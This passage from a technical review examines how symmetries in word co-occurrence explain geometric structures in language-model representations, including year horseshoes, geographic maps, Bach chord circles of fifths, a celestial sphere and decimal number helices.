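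In all of them, the leading components vary slowly across the country, in patterns that resemble the predicted ones. This test is weaker than the one for years. The researchers chose the numbers 10 and 20 by eye instead of fitting them to counts, although they report that the patterns hardly depend on the choice. They also judged the resemblance by eye, and the Gram matrices contain plenty of structure unrelated to geography. So the test supports the claim that nearby states have similar vectors and that similarity fades smoothly with distance, but it does not determine the kernel.

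### Distance along the curve

A horseshoe distorts distances along a timeline because the straight line between its tips is shorter than the curve joining them. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, asked whether distance along the curve matches the timeline better. They scale every vector to length 1 and assume that, for nearby items, the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) is a smooth, decreasing function g of the squared distance d² between the items. The squared straight-line distance between two unit vectors is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity. For a short step this is about −2g′(0)d², so the step's length is about √(−2g′(0)) × d. Adding up these steps gives a length along the curve that is proportional to distance along the timeline, however the curve bends.

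Modell and colleagues tested this on the years 1900 to 1999 in GPT-2 small, using vectors from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's activity into separate features. The years came in almost perfect order along the curve, with a rank correlation above 0.99, but distances were not proportional to the number of years, and recent years were further apart. When they replaced each year with the logarithm of the number of years before 2019, when GPT-2 was released, the correlation between distances along the curve and distances on this new scale reached 0.99. On the new scale, the step from 1989 to 1999 is more than four times as long as the step from 1900 to 1910.

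This stretching counts against plain translation symmetry, which would give every decade the same length. Measuring time logarithmically can restore the symmetry, but Modell and colleagues chose that scale after the linear one had failed. If the geometry comes from word counts, the counts in GPT-2's training text should show the same stretching, with co-occurrence falling off over fewer years for recent dates than for old ones.

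The two theories are also in tension. With an exponential kernel, the squared distance between nearby vectors is proportional to d, not d². A curve through such vectors has infinite length, because its measured length grows without limit as the steps get smaller. Keeping only the slowest waves makes the length finite. This may be why Modell and colleagues usually had to project the vectors into a few dimensions before distances along the curve made sense.

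### How much of the map static vectors contain

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, directly tested the world-model claim. He took the worldwide places and historical figures from Gurnee and Tegmark's data and kept the same training and test split. He replaced the Llama-2 activations with static embeddings from GloVe, word2vec and fastText, so no network processed the names. For names of several words, he averaged the word vectors.

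These averages reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death. The Llama-2 models reached about 0.9 for coordinates and about 0.8 for year of death, so the static vectors recover much of the map and the timeline, but not all.

Barenholtz then examined the source of the extra accuracy. Guessing the average position of each place's true country gives an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, better than any of the models. Guessing the average year of death for each figure's true century gives an R² that rounds to 1.00, because the data span nearly 2,800 years. A high R² can therefore come entirely from sorting names into countries and centuries. Within countries, the correlation between predicted and true latitude was 0.35 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 and 0.06 for GloVe. Within centuries, the correlation between predicted and true year of death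 was at most 0.12 for any model.

Averaged word vectors also don't distinguish between places or people that share a name, such as Springfield or Henry. Barenholtz therefore used Wikipedia2Vec, which learns one static vector for each Wikipedia article from the words around links to it and from the articles it shares links with.

| Vectors, on items with a Wikipedia2Vec entry | R², latitude / longitude | Median error for places | R², year of death |
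|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 |
| Wikipedia2Vec article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 |
| Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 |

The article vectors predict year of death with accuracy statistically indistinguishable from Llama-2's. For places, they match Pythia, an older open model, on R² but not on typical error. The comparison somewhat favors the article vectors because each name is already matched to the right article, whereas a language model has to work out what the name refers to. The vectors also come from Wikipedia, which is the source of the place list.

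Static word vectors seem to encode a map of places through regional vocabulary. Places further east have vectors closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and places further west have vectors closer to "ucla" and "purdue", though none of these words specifies a longitude. Under the symmetry theory, such regional vocabulary is enough to produce the map, just as seasonal words are enough to produce the circle of months.

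### The case for a world model

Barenholtz's results show that decoding accuracy cannot settle whether language models have a map, and he does not claim that they lack one. The within-country correlations probably understate the geographic information in Llama-2. Differences within countries make up only about 4 per cent of the variance in worldwide coordinates, so a probe fitted to the whole world gives them very little weight. When Barenholtz removed everything in the activations that country membership could linearly predict and fitted a new probe to the rest, Llama-2's within-country correlations rose to 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. He did not rerun the list of US places, where Llama-2 had reached 0.80 to 0.86 within a single country. Sorting by state might explain much of that result, but there is no static baseline to compare it with.

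Gurnee and Tegmark had already considered that a model might have a separate yes-or-no feature for each country. The probe could then create the map itself by weighting each feature by that country's latitude. To test this, they left one country at a time out of the probe's training data. For each place, they measured the share of other places whose predicted positions fell closer to its true location than its own prediction did. For the largest model, this share rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when the country was left out, while random guessing would give 0.5. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong position, which Gurnee and Tegmark called weak evidence for a map. Barenholtz found that every set of vectors, including Llama-2's, did worse than guessing the mean when whole continents were left out. When whole periods of history were left out, Llama-2 had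 a small advantage that sorting by familiar centuries cannot explain. It reached an R² of 0.19, while GloVe, word2vec and the article vectors all fell below zero.

The best reply to the static baselines is evidence that the models use these representations, which such baselines cannot provide. In the smallest Llama-2 model, Gurnee and Tegmark found a single neuron that tracks release dates. Holding it at different fixed values changed the decade the model predicted when given a song, film or book followed by "was written in 19". Setting one "space neuron" to zero hurt predictions most where the next token was a code for a tropical climate, and setting another to zero hurt them most where the next token was usually "Europe". Both effects seem to relate more to a place's region than to its exact position.

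Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, edited a model's representation of location. They gave GPT-Neo (1.3 billion parameters) prompts ending in "is located in the country of". At the twelfth layer, they changed the city's vector in 80 small steps so that a probe's estimate moved towards the true coordinates. This raised accuracy by about 0.2 percentage points, while steps in the opposite direction cut it by about 50 points, to almost zero. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model was already near its limit, so better coordinates could help little. But 80 steps away from the true coordinates may push a vector far outside its normal range, which could spoil almost any prediction, and they report no random-noise control for this experiment.

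A more specific edit moved Tokyo towards Buenos Aires. The scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan and China fell, though not by enough to change the answer. The scores came from a classifier that the researchers had trained on the model's last layer, not from the model's own predictions.

These interventions are strong evidence that the model uses the decoded information. However, they do not distinguish a map from a set of country features, because moving a vector towards Argentina's coordinates also moves it towards any features that mark a city as Argentine. A better test would move a city's vector towards another location in the same country and check whether the model's answers about distances and neighbours change to match.

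The symmetry theory explains how a map could arise from word counts, and it is compatible with the evidence whether or not the map guides a model's predictions. Karkada and colleagues even describe language models as developing "a form of perceptual grounding" from text alone.

### Horseshoes without neural networks

Principal component analysis produces waves and horseshoes from many kinds of smooth data, so statisticians object that finding these curves in a network may reveal little about the network.

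Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, analysed 669 votes by 401 members of the US House of Representatives. They used multidimensional scaling, a close relative of principal component analysis that places items in space so that their distances match a table of dissimilarities. The members formed two horseshoes, one for each party. To explain the shape, Diaconis and colleagues modelled politicians as evenly spaced points on a line from left to right, with dissimilarity 1 − e^(−d) between two politicians a distance d apart. If they had used d itself, the method would have returned a straight line. The horseshoe appears because dissimilarity levels off, so all pairs far apart on the line are about equally dissimilar. The same exponential describes the year counts. Horseshoes had already appeared in archaeology, ecology and psychology.

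Geneticists met the same problem in two dimensions. In many species, nearby populations are genetically similar, and Frichot, Schoville and colleagues (2012) note in *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation* that this alone produces periodic shapes in maps of principal components. John Novembre and Matthew Stephens had warned in 2008 that such shapes can be mistaken for traces of particular migrations. In 2023 Maxwell Shinn similarly warned neuroscientists about oscillations that principal component analysis creates from smooth data. In *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, a commentary on Shinn's paper, Dyer and Kording (2023) add that the method optimises particular statistical features of the data, which need not match the most intuitive explanation.

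The objection is strong against claims that the waves serve a purpose, since a horseshoe of years in Gemma is no evidence that the model computes with frequencies. It is weaker against the symmetry theory, which also derives the waves from smooth similarity. But it does make each successful match weaker evidence for the theory, because any smoothly falling kernel puts the slow waves first. The horseshoe in Gemma therefore does not show that word counts produced it.

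The kernel comes from the counts, and the theory then predicts the frequencies and relative sizes of all the waves in the vectors from a single number, σ. A bell-shaped kernel would give similar slow waves but far smaller fast ones, so the relative sizes of the waves can be used to distinguish the two kernels. The theory also predicts that irregularities in the counts will reappear at the same places in the vectors, as those from the world wars do.

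The circle of months is harder to dismiss as an artefact, because it remained after researchers deleted the months' co-occurrence counts with one another, so the smoothness of those counts could not have produced it. The theory also predicts that other symmetries will produce other shapes, such as the sphere reported for celestial objects, whereas an ordering along a line produces only horseshoes.

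## Musical chords and stars: symmetries beyond the circle and the line

The month circle and the horseshoe of years both come from shifts, but other families of words have richer symmetries. A musician can turn a chord upside down as well as move it up or down, and the angle between two stars stays the same under any rotation of the celestial sphere. In October 2026, Storan and colleagues extended the theory from shifts to any finite group, and to continuous groups such as the rotations of a sphere.

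### Blocks that a symmetry keeps together

If each month is assigned its value on a once-a-year cosine wave, shifting the months by one turns this pattern into a mixture of the cosine and the sine wave of the same frequency. Further shifts give other mixtures of the same two waves. The two waves therefore form a block that the symmetry mixes only within itself, and neither wave forms such a block alone.

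An irreducible representation, or irrep, describes the mixing in a smallest possible block. It assigns a matrix ρ(g) to each member g of the group, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining the two transformations. For the months, ρ(g) is a rotation of the plane, and Fourier modes are the simplest case of the theory. (With complex numbers, the cosine and sine split into two blocks of size one, but word vectors are real.)

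The theorem for finite groups assumes that exactly one member of the group takes any given word to any other. We can then pick a starting word and label every word by the member that reaches it. If the group leaves M* unchanged, the entry for words g and h depends only on the step between them, g⁻¹h, so we can write it as C(g⁻¹h). Now take a short list of numbers u and try the pattern ρ(g)u. Multiplying it by the table and substituting h = gk gives

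Σₕ C(g⁻¹h) ρ(h)u = ρ(g) [Σₖ C(k) ρ(k)] u

The bracket is a small matrix, the same for every word. If u is an eigenvector of it with eigenvalue λ, the result is λρ(g)u, so the pattern is an eigenvector of the whole table. With n words and a block of size d, the coordinates of word g are √(λd/n) times the entries of ρ(g)u, where u has length 1. The group determines ρ, while λ and u depend on the corpus.

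### Twenty-four chords

Western music divides the octave into twelve notes a semitone apart, which we can number from 0 for C to 11 for B. A major triad consists of a root and the notes 4 and 7 semitones above it, and a minor triad has the note 3 semitones above the root instead of 4. Any of the twelve notes can be the root, so there are twelve major and twelve minor triads.

*Musical Actions of Dihedral Groups* (Crans, Fiore and Satyendra, 2007) describes two operations that composers use on major and minor triads. Transposition adds a fixed number to every note, and inversion subtracts every note from a fixed number, both modulo 12. For example, subtracting from 0 turns C major, {0, 4, 7}, into {0, 8, 5}, which is F minor. The twelve transpositions and twelve inversions form the dihedral group of rotations and reflections of a regular 12-sided polygon. For any two triads, exactly one of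 these 24 operations takes the first to the second, so the theorem applies.

Storan and colleagues extracted 24,374 chords from 371 Bach chorales and counted how often triads occurred within three chords of each other. As they did with the months, they scored each symmetry by the share of the variance in M* that remains after averaging the entries the symmetry would make equal.

| Symmetry assumed | Independent numbers | R² |
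|---|---|---|
| Transposition only | 26 | 0.830 |
| Transposition and inversion | 19 | 0.822 |
| One circle of 24 alternating major and minor chords | 13 | 0.699 |
| One circle of 12, each major chord merged with its relative minor | 7 | 0.632 |
| The PLR group | 19 | 0.442 |

None of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords came close to 0.822.

Under transposition alone, the table needs 26 numbers: seven for pairs of major chords (0 to 6 semitones apart), seven for pairs of minor chords and twelve for mixed pairs. Adding inversion reduces the count to 19, and this step tests only whether the minor pairs have the same seven numbers as the major pairs. The tiny drop in R² shows that they nearly do, but transposition accounts for most of the fit.

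The PLR group, in the last row of the table, is built from changes that keep two of a chord's three notes, such as C major to C minor or to A minor. Crans and colleagues show that it is also a dihedral group with 24 members, and that for any two triads, exactly one member takes the first to the second. But its shifts move major chords up while moving minor chords down, which does not match how Bach used them. The prediction therefore depends on both which abstract group the data have and how that group acts on the words.

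### Why fifths are neighbours

The dihedral group has five kinds of two-dimensional block, which Storan and colleagues label E₁ to E₅. In an Eₕ block, transposing a major chord by one semitone moves it 30h degrees around a circle. The minor chords lie on a circle of the same size in the same plane, and the corpus determines the angle between the two sets.

In Bach, E₅ is the largest. Each semitone is then a turn of 150 degrees, which puts C major almost opposite C-sharp major. A fifth is seven semitones, so it is a turn of 1,050 degrees, or 30 degrees short of three full circles. The nearest major chords to C major are therefore G major and F major, a fifth above and a fifth below. This arrangement is the circle of fifths, the diagram musicians use to show which keys are closely related.

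E₅ ranks above E₁, which would put the chords in semitone order, because chords a fifth apart often occur together and chords a semitone apart seldom do. For pairs of major chords, the month formula multiplies the kernel at separation d by cos(30hd°). With h = 5, this factor is 0.87 for chords a fifth apart and −0.87 for chords a semitone apart. With h = 1, the signs are reversed. Music that moved mainly by semitones could have exactly the same symmetry and give a circle in semitone order.

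The next two planes are mostly E₂ and E₃. If we count in fifths instead of semitones, E₅ completes one cycle around the circle of fifths, E₂ completes two, and E₃ completes three. The planes are therefore in order of increasing frequency, as they were for the months.

The average cosine between predicted and measured vectors was 0.98 in the first plane, 0.94 in the second and 0.80 in the third. Shuffling the labels lowered the first-plane cosine to 0.40. As with the months, the kernel and the vectors came from the same table, so a nearly symmetric table almost guarantees a high cosine. Storan and colleagues also ran a fairer test, taking the kernel from some chorales and predicting the vectors for others. With the symmetry imposed, twelve chorales were enough for a cosine of 0.89, while it took about fifty to reach that with the raw table. With half the corpus, the raw table gave slightly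 better predictions, as one would expect if the symmetry is only approximate.

### Changing the symmetry of the music

Several researchers found the circle of fifths in trained networks before anyone derived it. Lahnala, Kambhatla and colleagues (2021), in *Chord Embeddings*, trained word2vec on the chords of 88,874 songs and found the circle among both major and minor chords. Related chords lay further apart when they were rare, which suggests the symmetry is weaker where the counts are small.

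Music also allows an experiment that would be hard to do with months, because a researcher can transpose a piece without otherwise changing it. In *Emergent Tonal Structure in Learned Chord Embeddings*, Ebrahimzadeh, Bernardes and Stober (2026) trained skip-gram models on Beethoven sonatas and Beatles songs, first in the original keys and then with every sequence copied into all twelve keys, which makes the transposition symmetry exact. Each minor chord has two other minor chords a fifth away. With the original Beethoven, 77 per cent of these were among the chord's two nearest minor chords in the embedding, and after copying, all of them were. For the Beatles, the figure rose from 75 to 96 per cent.

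This is good evidence that the symmetry of the data affects the geometry of vectors that a network learns by ordinary training. But copying also gives rare chords many more examples, so some of the improvement may come from less noisy counts. Ebrahimzadeh and colleagues matched the total amount of training, which does not remove this difference.

Shuffling the chords within each sequence kept the circle of fifths, so their exact order matters little, but shuffling them across the whole corpus largely destroyed the geometry. A complete shuffle should make every pair of chords co-occur at its chance rate, a pattern that is perfectly symmetric but favors no wave over the others.

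Brunner, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *JamBot*, had done roughly the opposite experiment. They trained a recurrent network to predict the next chord, identifying each chord only by an arbitrary number. The major chords formed the circle of fifths when the network was trained on 100,000 songs in their original keys, but not when it was trained on songs moved to a single key. The theory predicts this, because the symmetry comes from composers writing similar music in different keys. However, moving the songs also made many chords so rare that they dropped out of the network's vocabulary of 50, so a complete circle could not have appeared anyway.

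Storan and colleagues looked for the same structure in ChordBERT, a small transformer that fills in missing chords. *Modeling Stylistic Co-evolution in Symbolic Music Heritage Collections* (He, Smirnov and Li, 2026) trained it mainly on popular songs. Storan and colleagues ran the Bach chorales through it and averaged its activations for each triad at the third layer, which they chose because E₅ was prominent there. The cosine with the prediction was 0.91, against 0.29 for shuffled labels. But here they estimated the kernel from the activations themselves, so the result shows that the Gram matrix is nearly symmetric, not that the counts in ChordBERT's training songs would have predicted it.

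### A sphere of stars

In *Sky sphere representation in language models* (July 2026), Berdnikov and Liokumovich looked for a map of the night sky in seven open-weight models with 32 to 235 billion parameters. They used 85 bright stars, the 88 official constellations and 15 other objects such as the Crab Nebula. They put each name into 25 prompts, such as "the closest constellation to X is", and recorded the residual stream at the last token. They then predicted each object's position on a unit sphere using a linear map from the top eight principal components, fitted on all the other objects.

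In every model except gpt-oss-120b, the predictions were clearly better than chance. The best layers reached an R² of 65 to 85 per cent, with median errors of 12 to 21 degrees. A typical constellation has a radius of 10 to 15 degrees, so the map is coarse. Leaving out one object is also a fairly easy test, since a probe tested on Betelgeuse has already been trained on Orion, Rigel and the Orion Nebula.

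Berdnikov and Liokumovich checked whether the shape was a flat chart, which would have an edge where the sky's equivalent of longitude jumps from 360 degrees back to 0. They found no sign of an edge in the distances between vectors. The length of a star's vector had no consistent relation to the star's distance from Earth. Berdnikov and Liokumovich also asked whether co-occurrence could explain the sphere.

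The generalised theory has an answer. Suppose that co-occurrence depends only on the angle between two objects, and let t be the cosine of that angle. Many rotations take one star to another, because one can always add a spin about the star itself, so Storan and colleagues proved a second version of the theorem for this situation. The blocks are now the spherical harmonics, the sphere's equivalent of Fourier modes. Those of degree 1 are simply the three coordinates x, y and z, and rotating the sky mixes them with one another. Degree 2 has five patterns, such as xy and x² − y², and degree 3 has seven. The eigenvalue for degree ℓ is

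c_ℓ = ½ ∫ C(t) P_ℓ(t) dt, with t running from −1 to 1

where P₁(t) = t, P₂(t) = (3t² − 1)/2, and the later P_ℓ are the higher Legendre polynomials. The sphere is therefore only the first part of the predicted shape, just as the month circle was.

Storan and colleagues reanalysed the released activations and found roughly the predicted blocks in five of the seven models. In Qwen3-235B, the first four components were mostly degree 1 and the next five mostly degree 2. The first group probably has an extra component because one leading direction separates stars from constellations and mixes with the sphere.

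The symmetry is much rougher than in Bach. In those five models, the angle between two objects explained 40 to 58 per cent of the variance in the inner products, compared with 24 per cent in Mixtral-8x22B and 7 per cent in gpt-oss-120b.

### The prompt and the sphere

Berdnikov and Liokumovich started with more varied prompts and kept those about close neighbours in the night sky because they worked better. With prompts such as "the temperature of X is", the sphere was almost absent from the top eight components and only weakly present in the top 32.

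A theory of static vectors cannot explain this dependence on the question. One possible explanation is that the vector at the last token has to help predict the answer, and neighbouring stars have similar likely answers after "the closest constellation to X is". A sphere could arise from the symmetry of those answers, as in Du and colleagues' theory of next-token prediction. This would still be a data-structure explanation, but the relevant statistic would be which answers follow a particular question, not how often two names appear near each other.

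The LessWrong post *there is a globe in your llm* reports decoding the positions of landmarks on a globe from Llama-3-8B-Instruct's activations when the model was given only the landmarks' names. The average straight-line error was 535 miles. Because the probe could use the full activations, this result shows that they contained the positions, but not that the positions dominated their geometry.

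The models also do not seem to store precise coordinates in the sphere. When Berdnikov and Liokumovich asked the reasoning models directly for coordinates and let them think, the models placed most of the stars and other non-constellation objects within 1 degree of their true positions. Even gpt-oss-120b did so for over 70 per cent of them, although its leading components show hardly any sphere.

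### Astronomy books as a separate test

Finding spherical harmonics in activations is not independent evidence for the theory. If a Gram matrix depends only on angle, its eigenvectors must be spherical harmonics, whatever produced the matrix. Any kernel that falls off smoothly will also tend to give the low-degree harmonics the largest eigenvalues, so the objection about horseshoes applies here too. Connecting the geometry to data requires a kernel computed from text.

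Storan and colleagues tested 24 public-domain astronomy books and kept the four in which M* correlated significantly with the cosine of the true angle between objects. These were mostly guides that lead the reader from one part of the sky to the next. Together they contained 131,000 tokens and 39 objects with enough mentions. The average cosine between the vectors from the books and the true positions was 0.55, compared with 0.22 for shuffled objects. For Mistral Large 2, it was 0.92.

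The 0.55 is less impressive because the researchers chose the books by their correlation with t. The degree-1 eigenvalue is large when the kernel rises with t, so they came close to selecting for the result. Only about one book in 24 would pass this selection by chance, so some of these books probably reflect the layout of the sky. Degree 2 is a better test because the selection did not target it directly. The cosine there was 0.39, only slightly above the 0.35 that 95 per cent of shuffles scored below, so the support is rather weak.

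The small corpus could explain the modest scores. In simulations with a perfectly symmetric kernel and the same number of mentions, the degree-1 cosine usually fell between 0.27 and 0.56, and it reached Mistral's level with 32 to 64 times as much text. A language model's training data could easily include that much stargazing prose. But the text8 extract from Wikipedia, 130 times the size of the four books, showed no correlation with the sky, largely because names such as "peacock" and "mimosa" usually mean something else there. If the sphere comes from word counts, a model must separate the astronomical uses from the rest, and the theorem does not cover that step.

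The kernel from the books also correlates at 0.95 with the one from Mistral's activations, but two curves that both fall smoothly with angle will usually correlate strongly. A stricter test would estimate the kernel from a model's own training text and use it to predict the relative sizes of the degree-1 and degree-2 blocks before looking at the activations.

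## Numbers: shared decimal periods, different geometry across models

Language models partly arrange whole numbers in order along a gently bending curve, as they do historical years. The vectors for numbers also contain waves that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers, which a smooth similarity between neighbours cannot produce. These short periods come from the decimal system and the ways people use it, and they appear in every kind of model trained on text. However, models trained on the same text can differ in whether a linear probe can read a number's last digit from its vector.

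### The number helix

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, studied the embeddings of GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Each coordinate of the embedding has one value per number, so it forms a signal along the number line. A Fourier transform shows how much waves of each period contribute to that signal. The periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 stood out as sharp spikes. (A wave with period 2.5 also repeats every 5 numbers, so it belongs with 5.)

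After fine-tuning on addition, the model got 99.7 per cent of new sums right. Removing the fast waves from its attention layers cut accuracy to 78 per cent and mostly caused errors smaller than 6. Removing the slow waves from the other layers cut accuracy to 36 per cent and caused errors of 10, 50 or 100. The slow waves therefore seem to give the rough size of the answer, and the fast ones the last digit.

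Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, found a separate circle for each digit of a number in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Probes for these circles recovered all the digits of a number with accuracies of 0.91 and 0.92. In other bases, accuracy was mostly below 0.2. They also moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle, which should add 5 to that digit modulo 10, for example turning 375 into 325. Llama then produced exactly the intended number in only 10 to 15 per cent of cases, but edits along a single linear direction succeeded in less than 1 per cent.

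Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, combined the line and the circles into one formula. They fitted it to GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters. For a number a between 0 and 99, the formula for the residual stream is

h(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

where C is a matrix of fitted coefficients. With only one period, this is an ordinary helix, because the point goes round a circle while it climbs along a line. With four periods, four circles share the same line. The number 47 is at the same place as 7, 17 and 27 on the circle for T = 10, and with 2 and 7 on the circle for T = 5. For T = 2 the sine is zero at every whole number, so that "circle" has just two points, one for even numbers and one for odd.

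To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave them a sum such as a′ + b and replaced the vector for a′ with the helix-fitted vector for a. In GPT-J's best layer, this raised the score of the answer a + b by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the true vector, 6.13 for the first nine principal components and 3.09 for a polynomial with nine terms. The circles alone, without the linear term, gave 6.83. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility alone does not explain the result. Deleting the helix from the residual stream hurt addition about as much as deleting the whole vector.

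A model needs circles as well as a line to add accurately, because even small errors in position along the line can make the last digit wrong. GPT-J's line is very straight, with an R² of 0.997, but adding numbers on it gives the right answer less than 20 per cent of the time. GPT-J itself is right about 80 per cent of the time.

The helix is a good description of numbers during addition but not a complete one. The principal components did better than the helix when GPT-J had to divide by 5, multiply by 1.5 or solve x − a = 0. The leading component also jumps at 100, which is why the fit stops at 99. Over that range a wave with period 100 completes just one cycle, so the fit cannot distinguish a true period of 100 from the slow waves that any smooth sequence would produce. Kantamneni and Tegmark say that they chose 100 partly because our number system has base 10. The evidence for a decimal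 source therefore rests mainly on the periods 2, 5 and 10. (Llama apparently reuses its base-10 addition for questions about months and other cycles, according to *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026).)

### Why shift symmetry does not pick out ten

Karkada and colleagues list number lines among the sequences their theory of open timelines should cover. With the exponential kernel that fits the years, a wave with period 10 should be slightly larger than one with period 9 and slightly smaller than one with period 11, with no spike at period 10.

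Spikes can still occur under shift symmetry, though. If numbers ten apart occur together more often than numbers nine or eleven apart, the kernel has bumps at 10, 20, 30 and so on, and its Fourier transform has spikes at period 10 and at fractions of it. But exact symmetry would also require 23 and 33 to occur together as often, relative to chance, as 30 and 40, which seems unlikely because writers prefer round numbers.

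The digits in the input are not the direct source of the decimal structure either, at least in Llama 3, because its tokenizer has a separate token for every number from 0 to 999. The model receives 47 as an arbitrary index that doesn't indicate the digits 4 and 7, so it has to infer the structure from how people use the numbers. Mistral's tokenizer splits numbers into digits, but Levy and Geva found the same circles in both models. They presume that base 10 comes from a bias in the training data.

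Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) report in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* that different families of language models develop equivalent and largely interchangeable wave structures. In *Convergent Evolution*, Deqing Fu and colleagues found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, in recurrent language models such as Mamba, and in the static embeddings of GloVe and fastText. They also found these spikes without any network, in a list of how often each number occurs in the training text. Round numbers are presumably more common than their neighbours, which is enough to give the list a period of 10.

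This last result should make us suspicious of spikes. Nobody would say that a list of frequencies has learned arithmetic.

### A spike without separable classes

To see what a spike leaves out, sort the numbers from 0 to N − 1 into residue classes, which contain the numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by T. For T = 10 these are the numbers with the same last digit. Let e(n) be the vector for n. The Fourier component at frequency ν is

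F(ν) = (1/√N) Σ e(n) e^(−2πiνn)

and its squared length is the power at that frequency. Let Φ be the total power at the frequencies 1/T, 2/T, …, (T − 1)/T. Fu and colleagues show that Φ/N equals the variance of the class averages. So a spike means that the average vector differs between classes, but it says nothing about how widely the members of a class scatter around their average.

They prove that if Φ is zero, no linear probe can classify the numbers better than chance. But however large Φ is, the best linear probe can still be arbitrarily close to chance for some embeddings. A spike is therefore necessary but not sufficient for separable classes.

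The first part is worded slightly too strongly. When Φ is zero, the class averages coincide, so a probe cannot separate the classes perfectly, but it can still beat chance if they have different shapes. For example, if the even numbers 0, 2 and 4 are at −1, −1 and 2 on a line and the odd numbers 1, 3 and 5 are all at 0, both averages are 0, but a cut at −0.5 classifies five of the six numbers correctly. This does not affect the second part, which matters more here.

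The proof of the second part uses vectors with a single coordinate. Write n = r + mT, where r is the remainder and m counts the complete blocks of T numbers below n, and set

e(n) = Ar + Bm

A controls the distance between classes, and B controls how far each class spreads out. With T = 2, A = 1 and the numbers 0 to 3, the positions are as follows.

| Number | Class | Position with B = 0.1 | Position with B = 1 |
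|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Even | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Odd | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Even | 0.1 | 1 |
| 3 | Odd | 1.1 | 2 |

With B = 0.1, a cut at 0.5 puts both even numbers on one side and both odd numbers on the other. With B = 1, the numbers 1 and 2 are in the same place, so no cut can separate the classes. The component with period 2 is

½[e(0) − e(1) + e(2) − e(3)] = ½[0 − A + B − (A + B)] = −A

B cancels out, so the spike has a power of 1 in both cases.

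With four numbers, a cut still classifies three correctly, but the advantage over chance shrinks as the list grows. If B is large enough, the classes alternate along the line. A linear classifier can divide a line into at most T intervals, so its accuracy is at most 1/T + (T − 1)/N. For the last digits of the numbers from 0 to 999, this limit is 10.9 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

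The classes overlap because the spread within each class lies in the same direction as the difference between classes. If we instead use two coordinates, r and m, the four numbers form the corners of a square, and r separates odd from even perfectly. Apart from the mean, the square has exactly the same power at every frequency as the line with B = 1, so the spectrum, which sums power over all directions, can't be used to distinguish them.

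This also shows how numbers differ from months. Suppose the Gram matrix of the numbers had exact shift symmetry, with 0 following 999. By the argument for months, each frequency would have its own plane, orthogonal to the others. In the plane for period 10, numbers with the same last digit would share a single point, and the ten points would form a regular polygon. A spike at period 10 would therefore guarantee that the last digits are separable. If a model has the spike but its last digits are not separable, its number vectors cannot have this symmetry.

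### One text, several geometries

Fu and colleagues then trained their own models of about 300 million parameters each on 10 billion tokens of educational web pages. They used Llama 3's tokenizer and fitted linear probes to the embeddings of 0 to 999. They report Cohen's kappa, which rescales accuracy so that 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. For last digits, for example, an accuracy of 55 per cent gives a kappa of 50.

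In one set of runs, they kept a transformer and its optimizer fixed and changed what the transformer could learn from the text.

| Training condition | Kappa for the last digit |
|---|---|
| Original text | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers visible together | 77.2 |
| Context of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| One number visible at a time | 45.0 |
| Context of 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers swapped between documents | 28.8 |
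| Numbers resampled at random | Chance |

The Fourier spectra were nearly identical in all these runs.

For the swapped text, the researchers replaced the numbers in each passage with a run of consecutive numbers from other documents. The numbers still followed one another naturally but no longer matched the words around them. Kappa fell from 85.4 to 28.8, so much of the information about last digits must come from the match between numbers and words. In the run with one number visible at a time, the text stayed the same, but the attention mask blocked attention between numbers. Kappa was 45.0, so words alone provide much of the structure, and other numbers seem to add to it. But the mask also hides some of the surrounding words, so part of the drop may come from the shorter context.

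Resampling replaces every number with a random draw that preserves only the overall frequencies. The spikes also remained after resampling, and the theory for calendar months cannot explain this. M* corrects for frequency, so numbers placed at random would all have the same associations and therefore the same vector. The spikes probably come from next-token prediction. These models use one table both to read tokens and to score possible next tokens, so the vector for a number must reflect how common it is.

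In further runs, Fu and colleagues kept the text the same and changed the architecture and the optimizer. AdamW is the usual optimizer for language models, and Muon is a newer one that orthogonalises the updates to the weight matrices. Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 are recent recurrent networks, which read a text token by token and carry forward a summary of what they have read.

| Architecture | Kappa with Muon | Kappa with AdamW |
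|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4 | 72.1 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8 | 69.7 |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7 | 80.1 |
| LSTM | Not reported | Chance |

Neither optimizer is better for every architecture. AdamW trained the embedding table even in the Muon runs, so Muon could affect the number vectors only through the rest of the network. Each optimizer used one learning rate for all three architectures, so I would treat a gap as small as Mamba-2's as weak evidence that either optimizer is better.

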